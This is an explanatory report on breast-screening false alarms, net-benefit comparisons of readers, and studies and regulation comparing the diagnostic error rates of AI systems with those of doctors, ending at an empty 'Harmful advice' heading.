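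In England in 2023–24, 68,664 women had further checks after screening and 16,677 of them had cancer, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level*. About 1.95 million women had a mammogram that year, judging by the growth rate in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). The recall rate was therefore about 3.5%, and the detection rate was 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women screened. The detection rate is high partly because women in England are screened every three years and some of those screened are over 70.

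About one in four of the recalled English women had cancer, compared with one in 14 in the United States after tomosynthesis. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the American share much too low, at about 0.5%, which is roughly the share of all screened women found to have cancer.

### Why American radiologists recall more women

Solveig Hofvind, who heads the Norwegian programme, says in MDedge's *Much lower risk of false-positive breast screen in Norway versus U.S* that having two readers is probably the main reason for Europe's lower rate. But in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 screens, the second radiologist raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% by recalling women the first had cleared. In Norway, if either reader is suspicious, radiologists meet to decide together whether to recall the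 woman. This discussion can prevent false alarms, whereas letting either reader recall a woman alone adds to them.

Hofvind's team also points to experience and access to earlier images. European guidelines recommend that a radiologist read 3,500 to 11,000 mammograms a year, while US rules require only 960 every two years. Norwegian radiologists can easily look up a woman's previous mammograms, which American radiologists can't always do. Those earlier images may show that a suspicious spot has been there unchanged for years.

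Policy also affects how many women are recalled. US experts consider a recall rate of 5% to 12% acceptable, and a quarter of the American radiologists in the tomosynthesis benchmarks fell outside even that range. In England, according to *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade*, recalling more than about 7% of women at their first screen or 4% at later ones finds very few extra cancers, and most of those are low- or intermediate-grade DCIS, the kind most likely to be harmless. *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* reports that the Flemish programme in Belgium steadily reduced recalls at repeat screens between 2002 and 2016 without finding fewer cancers.

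Health systems can use the same improvement differently, as they have with breast tomosynthesis. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a pooled analysis which found that tomosynthesis increased the number of cancers detected in Europe, while recalls fell more in the United States. Clearer images let radiologists find more cancers, recall fewer women unnecessarily, or both. Radiologists who already recall few women have more to gain from finding extra cancers than from cutting recalls further.

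### The chance of a false alarm over ten years

A small risk at each screen adds up. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, used records of about 900,000 American women to estimate the chance of at least one false-positive recall in ten years:

- Yearly screening: 56.3% with digital mammography, 49.6% with tomosynthesis
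- Screening every two years: 38.1% with digital mammography, 35.7% with tomosynthesis

The chance depends heavily on a woman's age and breast density. With yearly tomosynthesis, it was 61% for women in their forties and 40% for those in their seventies. Among women in their forties, it ranged from 31% for those with the least dense breasts to 67% for those with the densest, because dense tissue can hide or resemble a tumour. These figures exclude a woman's first mammogram, when false alarms are more common.

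In Norway, 18.0% of women can expect a false alarm over ten screens, and 5.0% can expect one that leads to a biopsy or another invasive procedure. Ten Norwegian screens take 20 years, so these figures are not directly comparable with American figures for ten years, although people often compare the two. If the risk were the same at every screen, about 9% of Norwegian women would have a false alarm in ten years. The true figure is probably a little higher, because false alarms are more common at first screens. Even so, an American woman screened every two years is three to four times as likely as a Norwegian woman to have a false alarm within a decade.

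### Comparing two readers

Suppose two radiologists each read the mammograms of the same 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 50 | 54 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 6 |
| False recalls | 300 | 900 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 90% |
| Specificity | 97% | 91% |
| Recalled women who have cancer | 14% | 6% |

Reader B averages about 17 false recalls for each cancer found. Compared with reader A, though, B finds four more cancers and recalls 600 more healthy women, which is 150 false recalls for each extra cancer. If one of the four was overdiagnosed, only three of the women could benefit, and the figure rises to 200 false recalls for each of them. The overdiagnosed share may be higher than one in four if the extra cancers are mostly low-grade DCIS, as in England.

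A is better at clearing healthy women and B at finding cancers, so neither reader is simply more accurate. Both results could lie on the same accuracy curve, in which case A would get B's results by lowering the threshold. Researchers could check by asking both readers to score how suspicious they find every mammogram, which would reveal each reader's whole curve. A reader whose curve lay above the other's throughout would be better at any threshold.

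Overall accuracy (96.9% for A and 90.9% for B) does not help in choosing between them, because it gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless recall.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both errors on one scale by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the formula, in which n is the number of people tested and t is the threshold probability:

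- Net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Because the decision rule sets t = C/(B + C), the weight t/(1 − t) equals C/B, the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of catching a case. At a threshold of 2%, each false recall offsets 1/49 of the benefit of finding one cancer. Reader A's 300 false recalls therefore offset the benefit of finding about six of the 50 cancers, which leaves a net benefit of 44 per 10,000 women.

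| Threshold | False recalls that cancel out one cancer found | Reader A, per 10,000 | Reader B, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 43.9 | 35.6 |
| 1% | 99 | 47.0 | 44.9 |
| 0.66% | 150 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 48.5 | 49.5 |

Reader A is better if finding a cancer is worth fewer than 150 false recalls, and reader B is better if it is worth more. The formula can't determine which valuation is right. As *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out, patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve.

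The standard formula, like sensitivity, counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a full success. If one of B's extra cancers is overdiagnosed, removing it from the count moves the break-even point from 150 false recalls to 200, which makes the two readers nearly equal at a threshold of 0.5%. Also subtracting the harm of the needless treatment would put A ahead at that threshold.

The same calculation strongly supports using the second reader in the Dutch study, who added 82 cancers and 530 false recalls, or about six and a half false recalls per extra cancer. That is worthwhile at any threshold below about 13%, before allowing for overdiagnosis or the cost of the radiologist's time. The second reader added far fewer false recalls per extra cancer than reader B because the first Dutch radiologist recalled only 3% of women, and at such a low recall rate many more cancers could still be found with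 few false alarms.

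## The argument that AI makes fewer diagnostic errors than doctors

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone will probably soon give better care than doctors at tasks such as diagnosis. They added that a doctor who checks the AI's work is likely to make it worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, is an ambitious version of a common argument with five premises:

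1. Doctors misdiagnose a known share of patients.
2. An AI system misdiagnoses a smaller share in a test.
3. The two shares measure the same thing.
4. The test result would hold in practice.
5. Fewer misdiagnoses mean less harm.

If all five premises are true, patients would be safer with the AI. The first two usually come with figures. The other three are easy to leave unstated, and most of the argument's problems are in them.

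### Doctors' error rates and AI test scores

Researchers have found misdiagnosis wherever they have looked, from family practices to hospital wards, and their methods miss many errors. This is good evidence that doctors have a lot of room for improvement, but published rates vary widely, from 1.6% of English GP consultations, counting only likely or certain errors, to 15% of patients in Swiss hospitals. If an AI system errs in 4% of cases, these rates don't show whether it is better than doctors.

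The second premise has more direct evidence. Emanuel and colleagues reviewed studies published since January 2024 and concluded that generative AI, the kind that produces text, "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and the choice of tests. Most of those studies didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Current systems may therefore do better still. Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, runs the company Curai Health, and his co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. These financial interests are a reason to check the essay's evidence, but not to reject it.

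A high score can also come from memory, if a system saw the test questions during training. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, reports that OpenEvidence, which makes a specialist medical AI tool, raised this objection to a comparison in which general-purpose models beat specialist ones. Researchers can check for memorisation by keeping some test cases private, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) did in *First, do NOHARM*. Their test used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. When they deliberately let two models memorise the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the other models they tested showed that pattern.

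Scoring rules can also favour AI, because a checklist that gives a point for every relevant item rewards long answers. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, reports that in one paper comparing AI with doctors in several experiments, AI's lead was largest under that kind of scoring. These objections apply to particular tests and don't refute the general claim that AI now beats doctors on many of them.

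### Whether the two rates measure the same thing

Researchers can make the third premise true by having doctors and an AI system diagnose the same patients from the same information, and judging both against the same reference standard. The error rates can then be compared. Such a study is easiest where a definite answer exists. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* gives the example of coeliac disease, which pathologists can recognise in a biopsy of the small intestine.

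The premise that AI makes fewer errors fails when the AI's rate comes from a test and the doctors' rate comes from a study of ordinary practice. An AI system that errs in 4% of cases looks better than doctors in American clinics if their error rate is given as 5.1% of adults a year, but worse if it is given as 2.4% of visits. Only the rate per visit has a similar denominator to the AI's rate, because the AI's errors are counted per case.

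Studies of medical practice and tests of AI may also count errors differently, sometimes to the AI's disadvantage. Many studies of practice count only missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis, so a doctor who misses a stroke that nobody could have recognised has made no error. A test usually counts every wrong answer as an error, even if nobody could have got it right from the information given.

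Other differences favour the AI. In one study that Emanuel and colleagues cite, a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up or ask someone.

Case mix can reverse the result completely. Suppose an AI system solves 83% of hard cases and doctors solve 36%, scores much like those in some published tests. Hard cases make up 5% of visits. On the rest, the AI is right 96% of the time and doctors 99%. The overall error rate is:

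- Error rate = (share of hard cases × error rate on them) + (share of other cases × error rate on them)

The AI's overall error rate is 5% × 17% + 95% × 4%, or 4.65%. For doctors, it is 5% × 64% + 95% × 1%, or 4.15%.

| Errors in 10,000 visits | 500 hard cases | 9,500 other visits | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 320 | 95 | 415 | 4.15% |
| AI, right on 96% of other visits | 85 | 380 | 465 | 4.65% |
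| AI, right on 97% of other visits | 85 | 285 | 370 | 3.70% |

The AI makes about a quarter as many errors as doctors on the hard cases but more errors overall. If its accuracy on the other visits rises by one percentage point, it makes fewer overall. The AI and doctors make the same number of errors when its accuracy on those visits is about 96.5%, and a test made up only of hard cases can't show whether the AI is above or below that level.

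The share of hard cases matters just as much. If the AI is 96% accurate on the other cases, it makes fewer errors than doctors wherever hard cases exceed 6% of visits. The same system could therefore be worse than doctors in a family practice and much better in a clinic that takes difficult referrals.

A health service could also use the AI for the hard cases and leave the rest to doctors. That would cut errors to 180 in 10,000 visits, less than half the number either would make alone. But someone would have to recognise the hard cases beforehand, and some of them look easy, such as a stroke that looks like a stomach infection.

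### Whether test results hold in practice

Radiology offers the best support for the fourth premise. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) reports randomised trials confirming that AI can make readings of medical images more accurate and complete. Tests may also overstate how accurate doctors are in practice, because doctors take them without patients waiting. Doctors at work get tired, unlike AI systems, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report having made a major error.

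The premise is less secure outside imaging. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. In a written case, a doctor has already chosen which symptoms to mention and which tests to report, but a patient may describe the important symptom last or leave it out. When Wu and colleagues made small changes to case descriptions that should not have affected the right advice, every model performed worse.

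The people who use an AI system also affect its results. *When performance is not enough* (2023) argues that a simple comparison of human and machine doesn't predict how well the two will do in a clinic, where staff may follow the system's advice, ignore it or misread it.

To test whether AI makes fewer diagnostic errors than doctors, a hospital could run the AI on every visit for several months, hide its answers from staff, and compare both sets of diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have. This "shadow deployment" would give error rates for the AI and the doctors on the same visits, including the ordinary ones that tests of hard cases leave out. It would still miss errors in patients who recover and never return.

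### Whether fewer errors mean less harm

In the English GP study, 37% of diagnostic errors caused moderate or severe avoidable harm. If an AI system removed a random tenth of doctors' errors and added none of its own, harm from misdiagnosis should fall by about a tenth.

An AI system would replace some errors with others. Amoei and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which the doctor alone is wrong in 80, the AI alone in 60, and both in 15. Replacing the doctor with the AI would reduce the errors from 95 to 75, correcting 80 misdiagnoses but adding 60 in patients the doctor would have diagnosed correctly. Harm would rise if most of the 80 had colds and some of the 60 had heart attacks.

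The same question arises in the example of 10,000 visits. If the AI is 96% accurate on the other visits, it prevents 235 errors on hard cases and adds 285 on the rest. It would still do less harm than doctors if errors on hard cases were, on average, more than about 1.2 times as harmful as errors on ordinary ones. That sounds likely, but hard cases aren't necessarily dangerous, and some ordinary ones are. A typical heart attack, for example, is easy to recognise but disastrous to miss.

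More errors can even be the better outcome. The review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* includes a study by Cao and colleagues with these results:

| | AI | Local radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found, out of 76 | 70 | 25 |
| False alarms among 3,629 others | 198 | 25 |
| Total errors | 204 | 76 |

The AI made nearly three times as many errors as the radiologists. It also found 45 more ill people, with about four extra false alarms for each. For most serious diseases, that would do more good than harm, provided the disease would have harmed those people. If many of the 45 had a harmless form of it, part of the AI's apparent success would be overdiagnosis, which an error rate doesn't measure.

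A correct diagnosis also helps only if it changes what happens next. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Ranji replies to Emanuel's essay by citing a randomised trial from Kenyan primary care clinics. An AI system that advised clinicians improved their written diagnoses and treatment plans, but made no difference to how often treatment failed. Ranji argues more broadly that hospitals have spent decades improving things that are easy to measure, and that patients haven't always benefited. But one trial can't show that better diagnosis is useless. Many patients in primary care recover regardless of the diagnosis or treatment plan, so any effect on treatment failure may have been too small to detect.

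### Judging AI against perfection

The opposite mistake is to reject an AI system because it gets some diagnoses wrong, sometimes badly, without considering the errors doctors would make in its place. In the example above, a hospital that turned down the better version of the AI because it misdiagnoses 370 patients in 10,000 visits would continue to misdiagnose 415.

Isaac Kohane, a physician and computer scientist at Harvard, titled his 2024 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine* *Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have*. Wu and colleagues ask the same question about their own results. Depending on the model, following the AI's advice could have led to severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37%, more than following any of the models. Without that comparison, the 24.6% figure would look more alarming.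 Doctors who took the test with AI assistance did better than those without it, but still scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone.

Eight of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* compared AI only with the reference standard, which is correct by definition, and not with doctors. If an AI system had a sensitivity of 88% in one of these studies, a reader can't tell whether a radiologist would have managed 95% or 70%.

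AI errors are also easier to find than doctors' errors. A system's answers can stay on file, so a reviewer can check every one, while doctors often don't record the possibilities they considered. Counting only known errors would make AI look worse even if both were equally accurate.

Two reasons support holding AI to a stricter standard than doctors. A fault in a widely used system could affect thousands of patients in the same way before anyone noticed, whereas doctors' mistakes are more varied. The law on who pays for an AI system's errors is also still largely unsettled. But a stricter standard need not demand perfection, and whoever sets it should say how strict it is. If a hospital won't use an AI system until the system's error rate is half that of doctors, patients will continue to suffer the doctors' errors in the meantime.

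John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want an AI model to treat them in the emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't if an emergency doctor were available, but they might if the doctor were hours away. Whyte also argued that there is more to medicine than diagnosis. That is a better argument, but it concerns whether AI can replace doctors rather than which makes fewer diagnostic errors.

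Kohane's question risks setting too low a standard, because "the health care we have" can be very poor. A mediocre AI system may outperform an overstretched clinic and still be a worse use of money than hiring another nurse. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* warns that poor care can be worse than none, since it can lead to the wrong treatment.

### Choosing a human baseline

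The other 12 studies in the point-of-care review compared AI with specialists (five studies), non-specialist doctors or nurses (three), usual care (two) or expert panels (two). An AI system could outperform one of these groups and do worse than another, so "better than doctors" means little unless we know which doctors.

| Baseline | What the comparison can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | Whether AI outperforms a typical doctor at one task | Many doctors are better than average |
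| Specialist | Whether AI could replace a referral | Most patients don't start with a specialist |
| Team | Whether AI adds anything to doctors who consult others | Results depend on how the team works |
| Usual care, including delays | Whether patients would be better off if a clinic adopted AI | Slow to measure, and differs between places |
| No care | Whether AI helps people who can't see a doctor | A very low bar |

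The team baseline can mean several doctors or a doctor working with AI. In Amoei and colleagues' hypothetical audit, the doctor and the AI are both wrong in only 1.5% of cases, so a team that always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would cut the error rate from 9.5% to 1.5%. Real teams fall short of that. Emanuel and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a human to an AI that was already better than the human lowered performance. A hospital that compares AI only with a lone doctor could miss that a team might do better than either alone, or worse than the AI alone.

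In usual care, doctors can correct an early mistake, though this takes time. If a doctor wrongly diagnoses influenza and finds pneumonia two days later, the short delay may have done no harm. An AI system that suspects pneumonia on the first day should be credited with saving two days, not with preventing a missed diagnosis. The credit should be much larger if the usual delay is three months on a waiting list.

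The case for comparing AI with no care is strongest where people can't find a doctor. *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* (Bebinger, 2026) reports that about 17% of American adults have no primary care physician, and describes a woman in Massachusetts who called ten practices and found none taking new patients. But many of these people can go to an emergency department or a walk-in clinic, so their alternative to AI is often slow or patchy care. The 37% from Wu and colleagues doesn't measure their risk, because it comes from cases that had puzzled a doctor enough to ask a specialist, and leaving an average sore throat untreated would be far safer than doing nothing in those cases.

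The most useful baseline is the care the same patients would otherwise receive, which a single national error rate for doctors doesn't measure. In a hospital with specialists on duty, that care comes from its own staff, with their normal access to tests and colleagues. For someone facing a three-month wait, the baseline is that delay.

### What American and European regulators compare AI with

US rules don't generally require an AI system to make fewer errors than doctors. Manufacturers instead bring many devices to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a similar device already on sale.

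Tests of software that helps doctors read scans do involve doctors. For one group of this software, medical image analysers, the federal rule requires manufacturers to assess whether the software improves readers' performance and to measure how it performs alone (text on FindLaw). For software that helps judge whether a lesion is cancer, the FDA also expects studies of both readers and the algorithm, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*. In the reader studies, several doctors typically read many cases with and without the software. This tests whether doctors do better with the software's help, rather than whether it outperforms them. That makes sense because most of the detection and diagnosis software the FDA has authorised is meant to support a doctor's decision, as RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* notes.

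Even a system that works without a doctor doesn't necessarily have to outperform doctors to be authorised. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease on its own. The main trial tested whether the software met preset minimums for sensitivity and specificity, using a specialist image-reading centre's verdicts as the reference. It didn't compare the software with ordinary doctors.

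The FDA is considering comparing generative AI more directly with clinicians. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it suggests using either a panel of qualified clinicians, whose consensus represents the standard of care, or the median clinician. It also asks whether to use generalists or specialists, and says it may be right to test the doctor and AI together or the AI alone, depending on the AI's intended use, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

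The two suggested comparators, the median clinician and a panel's consensus, set very different standards. A system can match the median clinician and still be worse than half of clinicians. If the panel's consensus also serves as the reference standard, no system can beat the panel, because any disagreement counts as the system's error.

A system that sent everyone to the emergency department would rarely miss anything, but the tests proposed in the FDA's discussion paper would count needless referrals as harm, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should derive the requirements that pass marks would depend on.

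The FDA says that its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal rules could be years away. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which covers most diagnostic software, doesn't set doctors' error rate as a standard either. Manufacturers must show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, given the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and must consider the alternatives already available. Software that analyses tissue or blood samples falls under a separate regulation for laboratory tests, where performance is also judged against the state of the art. Doctors' accuracy can count as part of that state of the art, so a manufacturer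 may choose to compare its device with doctors, but neither regulation requires this for every diagnostic system. The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, adds requirements for accuracy and human oversight but doesn't require systems to beat a human error rate.

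## Tests of AI against doctors and alongside them

In recent tests on written or simulated cases, AI systems have diagnosed far more cases correctly than individual generalist doctors. Their lead was smaller when they were tested on the charts of real emergency patients. In a primary care clinic, reviewers found no clear difference in quality between the AI system's and the clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses. Doctors who can consult an AI system do somewhat better than those who can't, but often worse than the AI alone. Few of these studies compared AI with the care the same patients would otherwise have received.

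### Hard cases from a medical journal

The widest gap between AI and doctors comes from Microsoft's test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which *Science* published in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them.

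*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), describes the test. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case report reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI system asks for it. If the report doesn't include a requested test, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was unhelpful.

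The reference standard is the diagnosis in the journal. Another language model marks each answer and accepts those that would lead to largely the same care as the published diagnosis. Microsoft's own doctors re-marked 112 answers and disagreed with the model on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

MAI-DxO runs on an ordinary language model, which plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, argues that the underlying model accounts for most of the system's accuracy, and the preprint's results largely support this. OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of the cases by itself, 81.9% with the panel and 85.5% with several panels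 working in parallel. Weaker models gained more from the panel.

The panel did more to reduce testing. On its own, o3 ordered tests and visits worth about $7,850 per case, compared with $4,735 with the panel and $2,963 for the doctors. Heavier testing doesn't explain why the system scored higher than the doctors, because a version with a spending limit still solved 79.9% of cases for $2,396 each. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain it either, since the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

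The human baseline is a generalist working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists. The preprint's 21 doctors practised in the United States or Britain, and 17 worked in primary care. They attempted only the 56 newest cases and solved 20% on average, and the best doctor solved 41%. They couldn't use search engines, partly because a search could have turned up the published answer. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of cases, and ask whether a hospital team would be a fairer comparison. The *Science* study didn't include specialist teams either.

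In the *Science* results, the AI led doctors without references by 61 percentage points and doctors with references by 47. If the two groups of doctors were otherwise similar, the ban on references accounted for nearly a quarter of the 61-point gap.

None of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. A system that diagnosed a rare disease in every tired patient would not lose points for it on this test. Nori and colleagues say they don't know whether the gains would extend to common conditions.

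The *Science* study partly addresses this with a separate set of more typical emergency department cases. EconoTimes reports scores of 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for doctors, a smaller lead than on the journal cases but still a large one. The doctors' score doesn't measure emergency care, however. They failed on 53% of these cases, while 12.3% of patients admitted through the emergency department in Bern had a clinically meaningful change of diagnosis by discharge. Harder cases, stricter marking and the lack of a patient to examine could contribute to that difference.

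Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. That would be a much better test of whether the system outperforms ordinary care, but Microsoft hasn't given a start date.

### Charts from a Boston emergency department

In an earlier study in *Science*, Harvard researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview model information from the charts of 76 patients seen at a Boston emergency department, M3 Global Research reports. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

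A 12-point lead among 76 patients is about nine people, and each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The result is good evidence that the model was at least competitive with the doctors, but the size of its lead is less certain. The model gave the right diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time across all the study's tasks, which included classic teaching cases, so the real charts may have been harder. Newer models would probably do better, since o1-preview dates from 2024.

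The study tested how well the model and the doctors interpreted charts that someone else had written. A doctor at the bedside can also notice things that no one records in the chart.

Emergency doctors also have to decide what to rule out before they know much. Arya Rao and colleagues tested language models on successive stages of diagnosis. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diseases, a weakness that a test scoring only the final answer would miss.

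### Google's AMIE in a primary care clinic

AMIE is a chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models to question patients and suggest diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried it with real patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

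Adults with an urgent appointment typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched on a shared screen and could stop the conversation. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript before the visit. Eight weeks later, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records and decided on the final diagnosis. For 98 patients, they compared it with AMIE's ranked list:

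- Anywhere in the list, which had up to seven entries: 88 patients (90%)
- Among the first three entries: 73 patients (75%)
- First on the list: 55 patients (56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 66%)

A correct diagnosis in seventh place counts towards AMIE's 90%, whereas a doctor's misdiagnosis rate usually concerns the diagnosis that the doctor settled on, so the 90% is not equivalent to a 10% misdiagnosis rate for doctors. The 56% does not measure AMIE's accuracy in ordinary care either, because AMIE was listing possible diagnoses for a clinician who had yet to see the patient.

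Brodeur and colleagues calculated these percentages only for AMIE. To compare it with the clinicians, they cut both sets of diagnostic lists to the same length and had internists rate them without being told which was which. The internists found no clear difference in the quality of the lists or in the safety and appropriateness of the treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. Because the study had only 98 patients, the lack of a clear difference doesn't show that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good.

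The clinicians were attending physicians, residents and nurse practitioners. Unlike AMIE, they could examine patients and read their medical records. They also had AMIE's notes, so the human baseline included AI help, and the study doesn't measure how well the clinicians would have done without it.

The reference standard may have favoured AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement, without a confirming diagnostic test. Most clinicians who answered a survey had looked at AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. If AMIE suggested a muscle strain and the clinician then wrote "muscle strain" in the record, AMIE would be marked correct even if the diagnosis was wrong. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the 52 patients without a confirming test than for the 46 with one, though the difference could be due to chance.

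The patients were also a small and selected group. Fewer than 7% of the clinic's 1,452 urgent appointments during the study supplied a patient for the analysis. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, needed emergency care or had no computer. The supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, although they corrected or clarified something on three occasions. The absence of stops is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%.

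### Simulated consultations in Poland

A study of primary care consultations with simulated patients gave a much clearer result. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared Doctorina, a commercial AI system for patients, with eight Polish doctors, of whom five were specialists in family or internal medicine and three were residents. The study had no external grant, and six of its nine authors work for Doctorina or helped to develop it.

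Clinicians from outside the company wrote 150 cases, choosing common diseases in proportion to their frequency in Polish health service data. A language model played each patient and used a fixed set of facts to answer typed questions. The reference standard was a diagnosis that three clinicians had agreed on. Each doctor worked through 30 cases in a session of about six hours, without help from references or colleagues.

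Doctorina's first choice matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases and the doctors' first choice in 57.0%, a difference of 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.7 to 32.7). When acceptable alternatives also counted as matches, the figures were 97.3% and 85.0%, a gap about half as large. About two-thirds of the doctors' apparent errors were diagnoses that the case authors considered reasonable but had not put first.

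For the human baseline, doctors worked alone in a text chat and couldn't look anything up. Their 43% error rate is nearly six times the 7.4% that reviewers found in English GP consultations with new diagnostic activity. The two studies define errors differently, but it isn't plausible that GPs choose the wrong diagnosis in nearly half of ordinary consultations. The test is more useful for comparing AI with doctors under these restrictions than for estimating either one's error rate in a clinic.

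Several choices could have favoured Doctorina. The reviewers could see whether an answer came from a doctor or the AI. The company ran the software four times and excluded two runs because they used a different version. It based its main result on the remaining run with fewer technical failures. The excluded runs are a reason for caution, but the other eligible run gave a similar lead of 23.7 points. The simulated patient also used o3, the same model that Doctorina used for its AI doctor, which might have made their conversations smoother.

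That last advantage can't explain the whole lead, because general-purpose models from other companies also did well. Kimi K3 scored 78.7%, Claude Opus 5 74.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.7% when told only to pretend to be a doctor. GPT-5.6 scored 70.7%. Different reviewers marked these models, so small differences between their scores and Doctorina's mean little, but all four scored higher than the doctors.

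### Which doctors the AI systems outperformed

| Study | Patients or cases | Doctors | What the doctors could use | AI correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, *Science* | 304 hard journal cases | Individual physicians | Textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Microsoft, *Science* | Same cases | Individual physicians | No references | 83% | 22% |
| Microsoft, *Science* | Emergency department cases | Individual physicians | – | 80% | 47% |
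| Harvard, *Science* | Charts of 76 emergency patients | Physicians | – | 67% | 55% |
| Nkansah and colleagues | 150 simulated consultations | Eight family or internal medicine doctors | No references | 82% | 57% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 98 clinic patients | Primary care clinicians | Examination, records and AMIE's notes | 56% first, 90% in list | Lists rated about as good as AMIE's |

AI's lead over doctors is largest in the studies with the rarest cases and the least help for the doctors. The only study in which clinicians treated the patients and had their usual information found no clear difference in diagnostic quality. These few studies used different models, so they can't show how much each factor matters, but they suggest that AI wouldn't keep a lead of 40 or 60 points in an ordinary clinic.

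Older evidence was less favourable to AI. Nkansah and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and doctors overall, but found that AI did worse than expert doctors. The analysts judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Another study, from 2024, found that language models did worse than doctors on cases based on real patient data, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step. Both studies mostly tested models that companies have since replaced. Microsoft's test also makes the AI gather information step by step, and Microsoft's system did far better than the doctors. None of the studies in the table compared AI with specialists working in their own fields, so they don't show that AI now outperforms those specialists.

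### Harmful advice

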